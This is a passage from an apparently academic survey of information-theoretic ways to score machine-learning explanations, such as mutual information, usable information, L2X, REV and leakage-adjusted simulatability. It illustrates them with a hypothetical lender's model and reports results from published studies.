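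Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, argue for the conditional measure because *I*(*Y*; *E*) counts information already in the question. In one of their examples, the question is where mushrooms can be kept fresh. The explanation "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator" only combines the question with the answer, but a predictor that reads it will answer correctly, so accuracy cannot distinguish it from an explanation that gives a reason. Zhu and Rudzicz (2023), in *Measuring Information in Text Explanations*, keep the unconditional measure, which they call informativeness, and add *I*(*X*; *E*), which they call relevance. An explanation that repeated the applicant's details would score well on relevance even if those details did not affect the decision.

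Neither study cleanly measures how well explanations predict a model's choices, because Zhu and Rudzicz used the correct labels from a dataset, and Chen, Brahman and colleagues trained their predictors on correct answers. Zhu and Rudzicz report their results in nats, which are based on natural logarithms. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

### Why a perfect observer learns nothing

The conditional measure has a serious difficulty. Suppose the task model is deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same output for the same input, and the observer has the whole input and unlimited computing power. The ideal observer also knows the model's response to every application, which amounts to owning a copy of it. Such an observer can run the copy and read off the decision, so *H*(*Y* | *X*) is zero. An explanation cannot reduce the loss below zero, so

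*I*(*Y*; *E* | *X*) = 0 − 0 = 0

for every explanation. The true list of postcodes, the false story about debt and a page of random letters all score the same. Moving to a counterfactual test does not help, because the observer can run the copy on the edited application too.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, prove a similar result for decisions. In one of their examples, a physician has a patient's data, a model's prediction and an explanation, and must decide whether to order a biopsy. They show that an explanation a program derives from the data and the prediction cannot improve an ideal physician's expected performance. The unknown here is the disease, not the model's choice, but the result holds for the same reason. The program computes the explanation from what the physician already has, and by the *data processing inequality*, processing data cannot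 add information about anything else. Guo and colleagues conclude that anyone who offers such an explanation assumes that people fall short of the ideal.

Pimentel and colleagues ran into the same problem when they studied what the language model BERT represents about grammar. BERT computes its internal representations from a sentence, so they can hold no more information about the sentence's grammar than the sentence does. But a small program may identify nouns much more easily from the representations than from the raw text.

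Dropping the input from the measure avoids the zero but creates another problem. In *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science*, Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer (2023) treat a description of a model's behaviour as a way to predict the model's output from each input. They score it by the mutual information between its predictions and the actual outputs. If the model is deterministic, a copy of it gets the highest possible score. They call this answer degenerate because a copy predicts everything but doesn't help anyone understand the model, so they add a penalty for the description's length.

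### Observers with something left to learn

The score can be positive if the model chooses at random. Suppose the lender's model refuses a borderline applicant with probability 1/2. Someone who has read the whole application is then left with 1 bit of uncertainty about the decision. An explanation worked out from the application alone still adds nothing, because it cannot depend on the result of the random draw. But if a language model writes its reasoning before it answers, it may happen to write "the debts look heavy", and that sentence may push it towards refusal. A reader of the sentence then learns something about the decision that wasn't in the application. An explanation written after the answer can also score well, but it may do so just by repeating the answer.

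The more consistent a model is, the less information an explanation can add about its answers. If a model gives its usual answer 95 per cent of the time, only 0.29 bits of uncertainty remain once the input is known, and no explanation can add more than that. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) reports a related problem with a measure that compares a model's answer probabilities with and without part of the text masked. The measure works poorly when the model is nearly certain of its answer, which is common once training has made it confident.

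The score can also be positive when the model is deterministic but the observer has only part of the input. A broker who can see an applicant's debts but not the postcode gains 0.38 bits from the postcode explanation. The score then depends on what the experimenter hides, and the same explanation would score zero if the broker could see the postcode.

Jung and Nardelli (2020), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Personalized Explainable Machine Learning*, build this dependence on the observer into the measure. They represent what a user makes of an input by a summary *u*. It might be the prediction of a simpler model that the user has in mind, or a single feature such as the spacing of the eyes in a photograph. The value of an explanation to that user is

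*I*(*E*; *Y* | *u*)

and the best explanation is the one that maximises this quantity within some set of allowed explanations, such as those that name at most three features.

They work through a case in which the model and the user's summary are both weighted sums of features that follow a bell-shaped distribution. The information then depends only on how much of the variance in the model's output the explanation removes:

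*I*(*E*; *Y* | *u*) = ½ log₂ (variance given *u* / variance given *u* and *E*)

Suppose a lender's model computes a score of 3 × income − 2 × debts + account age, where the three features are independent and each has a variance of 1. The score has a variance of 9 + 4 + 1 = 14. For someone who knows none of the features, the best single one to report is income, which reduces the variance to 5 and provides ½ log₂ (14/5) = 0.74 bits of information about the score. A broker who already knows the income gains nothing from hearing it again, so the best feature to report is debts, which reduces the variance from 5 to 1 and provides 1.16 bits.

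If the explanation gave this broker both debts and account age, no variance would remain in the score. The information would then be infinite, because a continuous score has infinitely many decimal places and the broker could work out all of them. To get a finite number, an experimenter has to round the score or have the broker predict the resulting decision instead.

In Jung and Nardelli's method, the user provides a summary of each training example, and an algorithm then searches for the few features that, combined with those summaries, best predict the model's output. Their experiment had no human users. They predicted the brightness of a pixel in an aerial photograph of Helsinki and used the average brightness of nearby pixels in place of a user's summary. No one has yet shown that one number per input can capture what a person knows.

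A summary of the input also doesn't show how well the user knows the model. The broker may have every field of the application and be able to do any calculation, yet not know the lender's rule. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) proves that the data processing inequality does not hold for agents like this, who have beliefs about how the data behave but do not know the true frequencies. In its counterexample, an outcome depends on how far a number lies from the average, and the agent knows the number but not the average. Subtracting the average from the number helps this agent, though it would give an ideal observer no new information.

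The same could happen in the loan office. Suppose the model refuses people whose debts are well above the local average. A broker who does not know that average would be helped by reading "debts 12 points above average", even though a program could work it out from the postcode and the debts. The simulators used by Mayne and colleagues were in much the same position, since they had full records but no copy of the task model. Usable information accounts for such observers by limiting which predictors are allowed, instead of assuming an ideal one.

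### Choosing the most informative words

Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, used mutual information to produce explanations as well as to score them. Their method, L2X, explains a model's output by selecting a fixed number *k* of input features, such as ten words from a film review. If *S* is the set of selected positions and *X<sub>S</sub>* the words found there, the aim is to choose *S* for each review so as to maximise

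*I*(*X<sub>S</sub>*; *Y*)

where *Y* is the output of the model, right or wrong. They prove that an unrestricted selector reaches the maximum by choosing, for each review, the words that give the shortest expected message when a sender encodes the model's output for somebody who has only those words.

Nobody can compute this directly. A review of 400 words has more than 10¹⁹ possible sets of ten, and the exact calculation for each set would need the model's average output over all reviews with the same words in the same places. L2X therefore trains two neural networks together. The selector takes the whole review and gives each word an importance score. The predictor receives only the selected words, with zeros in place of the rest, and predicts the model's output. Since no predictor can have a lower average log loss than the ideal observer, *H*(*Y*) minus the predictor's loss is a lower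 bound on the mutual information, and training both networks to reduce the loss raises that bound. The bound holds for the true average loss, but the loss measured on a small sample can be lower than the true average.

One obstacle remains. Training adjusts each network by calculating how a small change in its parameters would affect the loss, but a small change in an importance score usually leaves the top ten words the same. During training, L2X replaces the hard choice with a soft one:

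1. It adds random noise to the scores and converts them into weights that sum to 1, with most of the weight on one word.
2. It repeats the draw *k* times and gives each word the largest weight it received.
3. It multiplies each word's numerical representation by that weight and passes the result to the predictor.

A small change in a score now makes a small change in the loss. After training, the selector runs without the noise or the predictor. It scores the words of a new review in a single pass, and the ten highest-scoring words become the explanation.

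Chen, Song and colleagues first tried L2X on artificial data where they knew which features mattered. In one dataset, the output depended on the product of two features, and neither was informative alone. L2X found the pair, as did two of the rival methods. A method that ranked features by their individual mutual information with the output would have missed both.

They then explained a neural network that classified film reviews as positive or negative and was right about 90 per cent of the time. When the network was given only the ten selected words, its output matched its original output for 90.8 per cent of reviews. People who judged the reviewer's attitude from those ten words matched the network's output 84.4 per cent of the time. That figure excludes reviews that seemed neutral from the selected words, which probably raises it. In an earlier study, people who read the full reviews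 matched the output 83.3 per cent of the time. The ten words were therefore about as useful to readers as the full review. This is weak evidence that readers learned anything about the network, because it was usually right and they could match it by simply judging the review correctly.

The L2X objective uses unconditional mutual information, as Jung and Nardelli point out, so it doesn't measure what the selected words add for a reader who already has the review. L2X looks for a small part of the input that can stand in for the whole, which is useful to someone who doesn't have time to read 400 words. An ideal observer with the full review and a deterministic network would gain zero bits from any selection.

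The objective also doesn't measure how well the unselected words predict the output. If a review calls a film "dreadful" in the first line and "unwatchable" in the last, either word may be enough to predict the output, and in that case selecting both scores no higher than selecting one. *Adversarial Infidelity Learning for Model Interpretation* (2020) changes the objective to *I*(*X<sub>S</sub>*; *Y*) − *I*(*X<sub>S̄</sub>*; *Y*), where *S̄* is everything outside the selection. The second term lowers the score when the remaining words still predict the output, so the selector has to include as much of the evidence as it can.

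Another gap comes from training the two networks together. The selector has read the whole review, so it could pick "the" whenever the output is positive and "of" whenever it is negative, and the predictor could learn this code. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) show in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that joint training of this kind allows a selection to encode the prediction.

Even an honest selection shows only which features predict the output. If the debt rule and the postcode rule agreed on every applicant in a town, both fields would score 0.88 bits, and the objective would not favor the one the model actually reads.

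## Information that a limited observer can use

A broker who can't do every calculation may learn from an explanation something that an ideal observer could have worked out without it. To measure this, *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) replaces the ideal observer with a *predictive family*, *V*, the set of forecasters available to the limited observer. The family might contain every rule that looks at only one field of an application, or every rule that a certain neural network can represent.

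Each forecaster *f* takes either some information or an empty input, written ∅, and returns a probability for each possible choice. With *E* for the explanation and *Y* for the model's choice, the family has two entropies:

*H<sub>V</sub>*(*Y*) = the lowest average of −log₂ *f*[∅](*Y*) that any *f* in *V* can reach

*H<sub>V</sub>*(*Y* | *E*) = the lowest average of −log₂ *f*[*E*](*Y*) that any *f* in *V* can reach

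These are the log losses of the family's best forecaster without the explanation and its best forecaster with it. The *usable information*, or *V-information*, is the difference:

*I<sub>V</sub>*(*E* → *Y*) = *H<sub>V</sub>*(*Y*) − *H<sub>V</sub>*(*Y* | *E*)

If the family contains every possible forecaster, this quantity equals ordinary mutual information, which is the same in both directions. The arrow shows the direction of prediction, which can matter when forecasters are limited. For them, *Y* may be easy to work out from *E* while *E* is hard to work out from *Y*.

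Xu and colleagues put one condition, *optional ignorance*, on the family *V*. If some forecaster in *V* can produce a certain forecast, *V* must also contain a forecaster that produces it whatever the input. For example, a broker who would have put the chance of refusal at 70 per cent before opening the lender's letter must be free to say 70 per cent after reading it. The best loss with the letter therefore can't be higher than the best loss without it, so usable information is never negative.

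### How computation creates usable information

An encrypted message holds as much information as the original text, because somebody with unlimited computing power could recover the text from it, but a human reader can't understand it. Xu and colleagues use this example to show that decryption creates usable information without changing the mutual information. Their measure of usable information violates the data processing inequality, and they argue that it should. The inequality sets a real limit on what a communication channel can carry, but it also implies that processing an image can never make its contents easier to recognise.

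The earlier lender, which approves large loans only for old customers and small loans only for new ones, gives another example. Suppose the family contains only forecasters that look at one field at a time. Neither the customer's history nor the size of the loan predicts the decision alone, so the best of these forecasters assigns 1/2 to each decision and has a log loss of 1 bit. The lender then adds a line stating whether the loan size suits the customer's history. A forecaster that reads this line has a loss of 0 bits, so the line gives this family 1 bit of usable information. It gives an ideal observer no new information, because it can be computed from the application. A line of random letters would not help either of them predict the decision.

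Measuring usable information therefore avoids the problem that, for an ideal observer, every explanation of a deterministic model scores zero. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) makes the same argument about the internal representations of language models. A unique serial number for each sentence would preserve all the mutual information between the sentence and its grammar, and so does BERT's representation, but the grammar is easy to extract only from BERT's representation. Pimentel and colleagues had inferred from the data processing inequality that it is not meaningful to ask how much information such a representation contains. Hewitt and colleagues conclude instead that mutual information is the wrong quantity to estimate.

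The answer fails if the family is large enough to contain the task model. Forecasters that can combine two fields already have a loss of 0 bits with the application alone, so the extra line adds no usable information. A neural network simulator could be in this position if it can represent everything the task model does. In practice, training will seldom find the best forecaster from a few thousand examples, so an experiment may produce a positive score even when the true usable information is zero. The measure doesn't account for how many examples a predictor needs to learn, as Hewitt and colleagues note, but prequential code length does.

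### Conditional scores and single examples

The 1 bit in the loan example is a conditional score, since the broker had the application all along. Xu and colleagues defined usable information for a single source, and Hewitt and colleagues extended it to several. For an application *X* and an explanation *E*, their conditional version is

*I<sub>V</sub>*(*E* → *Y* | *X*) = *H<sub>V</sub>*(*Y* | *X*) − *H<sub>V</sub>*(*Y* | *X*, *E*)

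An experimenter can estimate how much usable information the explanation adds by training one predictor on the application alone and another on the application and explanation together, then comparing their losses on new examples.

Researchers had often trained the second predictor on the new information alone, which can make a useful addition look worthless. Suppose a letter states only whether a rare exception applies. It predicts decisions far less well than the full application, so subtracting the application's score from the letter's gives a negative number, even though the letter settles the few cases that the application leaves open. Hewitt and colleagues found a milder case in ELMo, an early language model. They measured how much each layer helped predict a word's part of speech, beyond what the word itself revealed. The older subtraction gave 0.20 bits for one layer and 0.16 for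 the next. The conditional scores were 0.22 and 0.20, which halves the apparent loss between the layers.

When there are several sources, optional ignorance has to cover each of them, so a broker must be able to ignore the letter and still use the application. Suppose the model refuses exactly the half of applicants whose debts are high. The application records high debts as 1 and low debts as 0, the letter contains a random 0 or 1, and the broker's software shows only the sum. Without the letter, the broker predicts every decision. With it, the sum is 1 half the time, and the broker then can't tell whether the debts are high. The average loss rises from 0 to 0.5 bits, so the letter seems to carry −0.5 bits of information. Hewitt and colleagues give a real example of a family with this defect, neural networks with a frozen first layer. The frozen layer mixes the inputs, and later layers may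 be unable to separate them. A network that can adjust its first layer can ignore an input by giving it zero weight.

Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, break the average down into a score for each example, called *pointwise V-information*. They compared an input with an empty one. For an explanation *e* of the choice *y* on input *x*, the conditional version is

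score = log₂ *g′*[*x*, *e*](*y*) − log₂ *g*[*x*](*y*)

where *g* is the best forecaster in the family without the explanation and *g′* is the best with it. A single score can be negative even though the average over all examples can't, if *g* and *g′* really are the best. If the explanation lowers the probability of the actual decision from 0.7 to 0.6, the score is −0.22 bits, although the broker still guesses correctly.

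Ethayarajh and colleagues used very low scores to find mistakes in datasets. The sentence "Cynthia chewed", which annotators had labelled ungrammatical, scored −3.5 bits, and they suggest that the label is wrong. In a simulation test, the label is the choice the task model made, so it can't be wrong in this sense. A very low score there means the explanation strongly suggested a choice the model didn't make.

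These scores also depend on the whole set of examples, because the forecasters learn from all of it. For example, a letter naming a listed postcode provides many bits if few applicants live in listed postcodes, but almost none if nearly all of them do.

### REV and the bare restatement

Conditioning on the question still lets an explanation score well by repeating the answer. REV, the method of Chen and colleagues, therefore takes as its baseline *b* a vacuous restatement like the one about mushrooms and the refrigerator. The procedure has four steps:

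1. A language model turns each question and answer into a baseline sentence.
2. One evaluator, *g′*, learns to produce the answer from the baseline sentence alone. A second, *g*, learns to produce it from the baseline sentence and an explanation. In the main experiments both are copies of T5 Large, a language model from 2019.
3. For a new explanation *r* of an answer *y*, the score is log *g*[*r*, *b*](*y*) − log *g′*[*b*](*y*).
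4. The average of these scores over a test set is the REV score for that set.

A positive score means that the explanation makes the answer *y* more probable than the restatement does. Zero means it adds nothing to the restatement, and a negative score means it makes the answer less probable than the restatement does. Since *y* can be wrong, an explanation that supports a wrong answer well also gets a positive score.

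REV's evaluators learn from correct answers and human explanations, so REV measures how strongly an explanation supports an answer by the standards of those examples. A model with strange but consistent reasons could therefore get low scores when it describes them accurately.

Chen and colleagues compared REV with two scores based on accuracy. Leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) trains its predictor on the task model's own answers, while rationale quality (RQ) trains its predictor on correct answers. Both measure how much an explanation improves the predictor's accuracy, and LAS averages this gain separately over explanations that give the answer away and those that don't. The main comparison used ECQA, a set of everyday questions with five possible answers each and explanations written by people, with another copy of T5 Large as the task model.

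| Answer and explanation | Average REV score |
|---|---|
| Correct answer, explained by a person | 0.79 |
| Correct answer, explained by the model | 0.78 |
| Model's own answer, followed by its explanation | 0.58 |
| Model's explanation, followed by its own answer | 0.56 |

The human explanations ranked first on all three scores, but the vacuous sentences also scored high on LAS and RQ. Explanations written before the answer scored higher than those written after it on LAS and RQ, but lower on REV.

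People ranked the kinds of explanation in the same order as REV did in the table. Three crowdworkers judged each kind for 230 questions, deciding first whether the explanation justified the answer and then how much it added. But they were rating the quality that Chen and colleagues designed REV to measure, and they didn't have to predict the model's answer to another question. Hase and Bansal had found that ratings of explanations are a poor guide to whether explanations help people make such predictions.

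A second comparison with human judgements used 250 explanations that GPT-3, a model from 2020, wrote for correct answers. In 80 per cent of cases, the sign of the REV score matched the human judgement of whether the explanation supported the answer. LAS was zero for 56 per cent of these explanations, and RQ for 60 per cent. A zero does not show whether the explanation supported the answer, because the predictor may have been right without it.

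REV also gives lower scores to sentences that mention the answer without explaining it. For 250 questions, Chen and colleagues replaced the human explanation with a sentence about the answer, taken from a database of general facts, and the average score fell from 1.14 to 0.26. One question asked how dogs communicate, with the answer "bark", and the replacement sentence "Bark is covering" scored −4.37.

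Scores for individual explanations are less reassuring. Asked what is likely to happen after a day of housework, the model answered "get tired" and explained that "it's likely to happen if you are getting tired". This explanation nearly repeats the answer, yet it scored 1.36. A human explanation that people get to space in a specially designed vehicle called a space shuttle scored 0.32.

Part of the reason may be that questions differ in the maximum score they allow. No probability can exceed 1, so an explanation can't score more than the evaluator's loss on the baseline sentence alone. The human explanations on ECQA averaged 0.79, so the average baseline loss was at least 0.79. Every baseline sentence contains the answer, so the evaluator must have had trouble picking it out, and some of what REV counts as new information may be help in finding it. A better evaluator would have a lower baseline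 loss, which would reduce the maximum score for any explanation. Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) raise a similar objection in *RORA*.

The choice of target also matters in an experiment by Chen and colleagues, who added noise to the task model's input until its answers and explanations were badly degraded. LAS dropped less than the other scores. They treat this as a weakness of LAS and suggest that its predictor had overfitted to bad pairs of answers and explanations. But the smaller drop need not be a fault in a test of simulatability. If the lender's model fails in a regular way, a good broker should be able to predict its bad answers.

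### Explanation channels

REV scores an explanation by the information it adds to a restatement. Zhu and Rudzicz instead treat an explanation as the output of two communication channels, one from the input and one from the answer. Their relevance score, *I*(*X*; *E*), is the mutual information between the input and the explanation, and their informativeness score, *I*(*Y*; *E*), is the mutual information between the answer and the explanation.

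The experiments tested two kinds of explanation on pairs of sentences, where the task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. One kind was the words that people had highlighted as important. The other was prose by ChatGPT, which received the two sentences and the correct label, rather than a model's own choice, and continued a statement that ended in "because".

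Both scores need numbers in place of text, so Zhu and Rudzicz passed everything through an *embedding*, a program that turns a text into a long list of numbers. For relevance they used a method called InfoNCE. A scoring function receives a batch of *N* inputs and their *N* explanations and tries to match them up, and the estimate is

ln *N* − average loss in picking the right explanation

With batches of 64, the estimate can't exceed ln 64, or 4.16 nats, and the highest scores they list reach that limit. They measured informativeness using V-information with a very small family of predictors, which compute a weighted sum of the embedding's numbers for each label. One predictor received the explanation and another received random noise.

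Relevance largely reflected shared wording. With two of the three embeddings, measures of overlap in words and meaning accounted for 57 and 60 per cent of the variation in the relevance of ChatGPT's explanations. Informativeness was harder to explain, as another language model's ratings of the reasoning accounted for at most 21 per cent of its variation.

Zhu and Rudzicz also found a slight trade-off in the prose explanations, where those with more information about the input tended to have less about the label. They found no trade-off in the highlighted words, and suggest that people who can only select from the given text have less freedom to favour one kind of information over the other. The table gives the rank correlation between relevance and informativeness across 2,000 test examples.

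| Embedding | ChatGPT's prose | Highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| Cohere | −0.142 | +0.044 |
| OpenAI | −0.056 | −0.059 |
| RoBERTa | −0.050 | −0.042 |

The correlations are all negative for prose and mixed in sign for highlighted words, but all of them are tiny. Even −0.142 corresponds to about 2 per cent of shared variation. With two of the embeddings, the correlations for prose and highlighted words are almost the same, so the contrast between the two kinds of explanation comes mainly from the Cohere embedding.

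### Choosing the family

One objection to usable information is that the experimenter partly chooses the score by choosing the family of forecasters. The line about loan size and customer history gives 1 bit to forecasters that read one field and nothing to forecasters that read two. A larger family can also raise the score. Adding forecasters can lower the best loss but never raise it, both with and without the explanation, so the difference between the two losses may grow or shrink. For example, "Rule 7 applies" gives nothing to a family that can't connect the rule's number to a decision, but may give a good deal to one that can.

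Experiments suggest that changing the family affects scores more than rankings. When Chen and colleagues replaced T5 Large with three other evaluators, the scores changed, but the four kinds of explanation on ECQA stayed in the same order. This is a mild test, because all four evaluators were language models trained on the same examples. Ethayarajh and colleagues compared scores for single examples across four language models. The correlations between models were above 0.80 on one dataset, but between 0.40 and 0.65 on another that held less usable information. A score for one explanation can therefore depend as much on the simulator as on the explanation, especially when there is little usable information.

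The estimate also depends on the embedding, which determines what the predictors receive. Zhu and Rudzicz estimated the relevance of the highlighted words at 3.41 nats with OpenAI's embedding and 0.06 with RoBERTa's.

An explanation's usefulness depends on who is using it. A technical account of a model's parameters may help an engineer but not an applicant, and a single score for both would hide that difference. Mutual information also makes an assumption about the observer, namely that they can use every possible forecaster, which no real observer can. Xu and colleagues regard the explicit statement of such assumptions as "a feature instead of a bug". Hewitt and colleagues treat the family of forecasters as a hypothesis about how the information is laid out, to be chosen for reasons outside the measurement, and they decline to name a correct one.

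This reply is persuasive when the predictive family resembles the people who will read the explanation. For a loan office, that means choosing the family based on what brokers can do, before anyone sees the scores. A fine-tuned T5 Large is a convenient family, but similarity to how brokers read was not the reason for choosing it.

Usable information also assumes that the observer always finds the best forecaster in the family, including one that ignores the explanation if it doesn't help. People don't always do this, whichever family is chosen. The participant in Hong and Roth's study who abandoned a correct guess after reading about mail carriers would have done better to ignore the explanation. Usable information can't measure that kind of harm because it never falls below zero, so the harm shows only in the forecasts that people actually make.

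## When the explanation gives away the answer

Suppose every letter from the lender reads either "refused, because the application was refused" or "approved, because the application was approved". A broker who sees the letter before guessing will predict every decision correctly. Guessing "approved" every time is right for 70 in 100 of the postcode model's decisions, so the letters give a simulatability gain of 30 points, or 100 per cent after normalisation. They also reduce the number of bits needed to transmit 100 decisions from 88 to zero. No explanation can score higher on either measure. The true list of postcodes scores the same as the letters, and the debt explanation scores lower, with a gain of 22 points and a saving of 50 bits.

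*Label leakage* occurs when an explanation reveals the model's choice without showing how the model reached it. It can occur whenever the simulator is given the explanation of the same decision it has to predict. Conditioning on the application does not prevent it. Jiang and colleagues found this on a set of yes-or-no questions, using the correct answer as the target instead of a model's choice. Conditional usable information was 0.12 for relevant facts that people had collected and 0.67 for a sentence that just stated the answer.

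### Codes hidden in a highlight

Anybody who reads the lender's letters can see they are empty. An explanation that highlights part of the input can give away the answer less obviously, as L2X's selector could by choosing different words for positive and negative reviews. Suppose a program shows the broker only the applicant's income when the model refused the application, and only the age of the accounts when the model approved it. Neither field affects the decision, but a broker who has seen a few dozen past cases can learn the code and predict every new one.

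Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, call this *encoding*. Such explanations predict better than the values they display should allow, and they define this extra predictive power through conditional dependence. In the loan office, suppose the model refuses 30 per cent of all applicants who earn £30,000, but 100 per cent of those whose £30,000 income the program chose to display. A broker who sees a refused applicant's income therefore gains log₂ (1/0.3) = 1.74 bits from the program's choice of field, and nothing from the income itself. If the program always displayed the postcode, its choice of field would add nothing and the explanation would not be encoding.

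A program can also encode its answer while displaying real reasons. Suppose it shows the postcode of each refused applicant and the income of each approved one. The postcode explains the refusals, but when the program displays an income, the broker can infer that the postcode is not on the list, whatever the income is. Jethani and colleagues describe a similar problem with features that only determine which other features matter. For a patient with chest pain, a blood test for heart injury might determine whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is the better guide to the risk of death. A program could display whichever image matters and leave out the blood test, because the choice of image already reveals the test result.

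Jethani and colleagues showed that L2X's jointly trained networks can encode the answer in the choice of a single pixel. The selector received images of handwritten digits and passed one pixel from each to the predictor, which identified the correct digit 96.0 per cent of the time. The pixel's position can stand for one of the ten digits, even though a single pixel can't show a digit's shape. They also proved that if the input fully determines the class, and there are at least as many features as classes, a selector penalised for each feature it uses does best by passing on at most one.

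Training a new predictor on the selected pixels would not expose the trick, because it could learn the same code. Jethani and colleagues instead trained an evaluator, EVAL-X, on images in which each pixel had a 50 per cent chance of being hidden. Random selections contain no code, so EVAL-X learns only what the visible pixels reveal about the digit. Given the single pixels L2X selected, it identified the digit correctly 11.4 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing. They then built REAL-X, whose selector is trained to choose pixels from which a predictor trained in the same way as EVAL-X can identify the digit. Given REAL-X's selections, EVAL-X identified 86.7 per cent of the digits correctly.

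This protection makes the evaluator's task harder, because it must learn to predict from any subset of the pixels, not just the subsets a selector would choose. On one artificial dataset, REAL-X always found the feature that determined which others mattered, while a jointly trained method called INVASE found it 41 per cent of the time. But 10.7 per cent of the features REAL-X selected were irrelevant, compared with 1.3 per cent for INVASE. The approach also needs a fixed set of features to hide, which prose does not provide. Puli and colleagues found encoding in explanations generated by a large language model too, so the problem isn't confined to networks trained together.

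### Leakage-adjusted simulatability

For explanations in prose, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, proposed sorting the explanations by whether they leak. Their score, LAS, uses one simulator, trained on the task model's outputs. During training they randomly hide either the input or the explanation, so that the simulator learns to predict from one alone as well as from both. The score then takes three steps:

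1. Give the simulator each explanation without the input. If it predicts the model's choice correctly, count the explanation as leaking.
2. Within the leaking group and the non-leaking group separately, compute the simulatability gain.
3. Average the two gains, giving each group equal weight whatever its size.

Suppose 90 of the lender's 100 explanations leak:

| Group | Decisions | Correct without explanations | Correct with explanations | Gain |
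|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 90 | 63 | 90 | 30 points |
| Non-leaking | 10 | 6 | 7 | 10 points |

The ordinary gain is 97 − 69 = 28 points, and LAS is (30 + 10)/2 = 20 points. Weighting the two groups equally keeps the large leaking group from dominating the score, but it also makes the score more sensitive to chance in the small non-leaking group. One more correct prediction among the ten non-leaking cases would raise the ordinary gain by 1 point and LAS by 5.

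Grouping the explanations does not remove the leak either. Explanations in the leaking group still get credit for all 27 predictions they corrected, even if each one only restated the decision. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) question how averaging the groups solves the problem. They also point out that LAS is undefined when every explanation leaks, because one group is then empty. If 99 of the 100 explanations leak, half the score depends on the one that doesn't.

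Non-leaking groups are often small. Hase and colleagues estimate that human explanations leak the answer about 85 per cent of the time in CoS-E, a set of everyday multiple-choice questions, and about 97 per cent in e-SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. In these estimates, the simulator was predicting the answer people had given, not a task model's choice. Hase and colleagues want to measure what an explanation contributes besides the answer, and they do not regard leakage as a fault in itself.

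By their measure, human explanations scored 14.7 points on the everyday questions and 4.3 on the sentence pairs. The best of four methods for generating explanations, all built on the small language model T5-Base, scored 10.3 and 6.7. That method writes an explanation for every possible answer, and the task model then chooses an answer after seeing the explanations. On the sentence pairs, the simulator predicted 99.8 per cent of the task model's choices, but the method's LAS score had a margin of error of ±4.5 points. When Hase and colleagues replaced the T5 simulator with RoBERTa, another language model, the score for human explanations on the sentence pairs fell from 4.3 to −1.1.

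Three of the researchers also acted as simulators on 600 examples, chosen to balance the groups. They could tell the answer from 87 of the 214 explanations that T5 had classed as non-leaking. In a separate test, crowdworkers rated explanations for quality, and the best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation leaked.

Hase and colleagues also tried training a model to leak less. They rewarded the model when the simulator could predict its answer from the input and explanation together, and penalised it when the explanation alone was enough. For one method on the everyday questions, leakage fell from 86 to 75 per cent and LAS rose from −1.3 to 3.1. But only one of the four changes in LAS from this training was statistically significant, and it was for a different method.

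### Withholding the explanation at the test

Pruthi and colleagues avoid the problem by changing when the simulator sees explanations. They call the task model the teacher and the simulator the student. The student trains on inputs with the teacher's outputs and explanations, then predicts the teacher's outputs on new inputs without explanations. A second student trains on the same inputs and outputs without explanations. The score is the difference in accuracy between the two students. An explanation that only restates the output doesn't help under this test. For example, a broker trained on "refused, because the application was refused" learns nothing from it that would help predict the decision on the next applicant.

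In the main experiment, the teacher was a neural network that classified film reviews as positive or negative, and each explanation highlighted a tenth of the words in a review. One method trained the student to put its own *attention* (the weights a network gives to different words as it processes a text) on the highlighted words. The table shows the percentage of the teacher's outputs that one student predicted after this training on 1,000 or 2,000 reviews.

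| Highlighted words | How the method chooses them | 1,000 reviews | 2,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | The teacher's own attention weights | 93.9 | 95.2 |
| Integrated gradients | The summed effects of small changes on a path from a reference input to the review | 92.6 | 93.6 |
| Layer conductance | The influence that passes through the network's first layer | 92.3 | 93.5 |
| DeepLIFT | The contribution to the difference from a blank reference input | 92.0 | 93.4 |
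| Gradient × input | The effect of a small change, weighted by the word's numerical representation | 91.7 | 92.2 |
| Gradient norm | The size of the effect of a small change | 91.6 | 92.4 |
| None | No explanation | 91.5 | 92.6 |
| LIME | A simple linear model fitted around the review | 91.3 | 92.6 |
| Random | Words picked by chance | 90.6 | 92.4 |
| Code for the answer | The first tenth of the review if positive, the next tenth if negative | 82.8 | 88.3 |

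The explanations in the last row deliberately encode the answer, so a student that saw them during the test would get a perfect score. Here the student saw them only during training, and they reduced its accuracy by 8.7 points after 1,000 reviews because they trained it to attend to the wrong words.

Attention might have ranked first because this way of training favors it. To check, Pruthi and colleagues also trained students to predict the highlights as a second task. Attention still did well, and for a student with no attention mechanism it came a close second to layer conductance. Across all pairings of students and training methods, the rankings of the explanation methods had an average rank correlation of 0.52, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

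The second-task results also show a weakness in the test. The student with no attention mechanism, trained on 4,000 reviews, reached 71.1 per cent without explanations, 75.8 with random highlights and 77.4 with the code for the answer, although Pruthi and colleagues conclude that the code never beats training without explanations. They don't mark these differences as statistically significant, but the pattern suggests that a second task can help a student learn regardless of what the highlights contain. Random highlights are therefore a better baseline than no highlights. With the teacher's attention weights, the student reached 78.1 per cent, only 2.3 points higher than with random highlights.

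Withholding explanations also makes the score depend on how much the student has learned from examples. In a question-answering test, explanations improved the student's score by 7.9 points after 250 examples and 2.9 after 4,000, and the benefit was gone by 16,000. Pruthi and colleagues allow only explanations that people can understand, such as highlighted words, and use students built differently from the teacher, to stop explanations from just listing the teacher's parameters.

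Human students showed no measurable benefit from the explanations. Thirty crowdworkers each studied 40 reviews with highlighted words, then guessed the model's output on 20 reviews without highlights. Those who had seen random words highlighted were right 75 per cent of the time on average, compared with 69 per cent for words chosen by attention and 68 per cent for words chosen by LIME, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

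### ALMANACS

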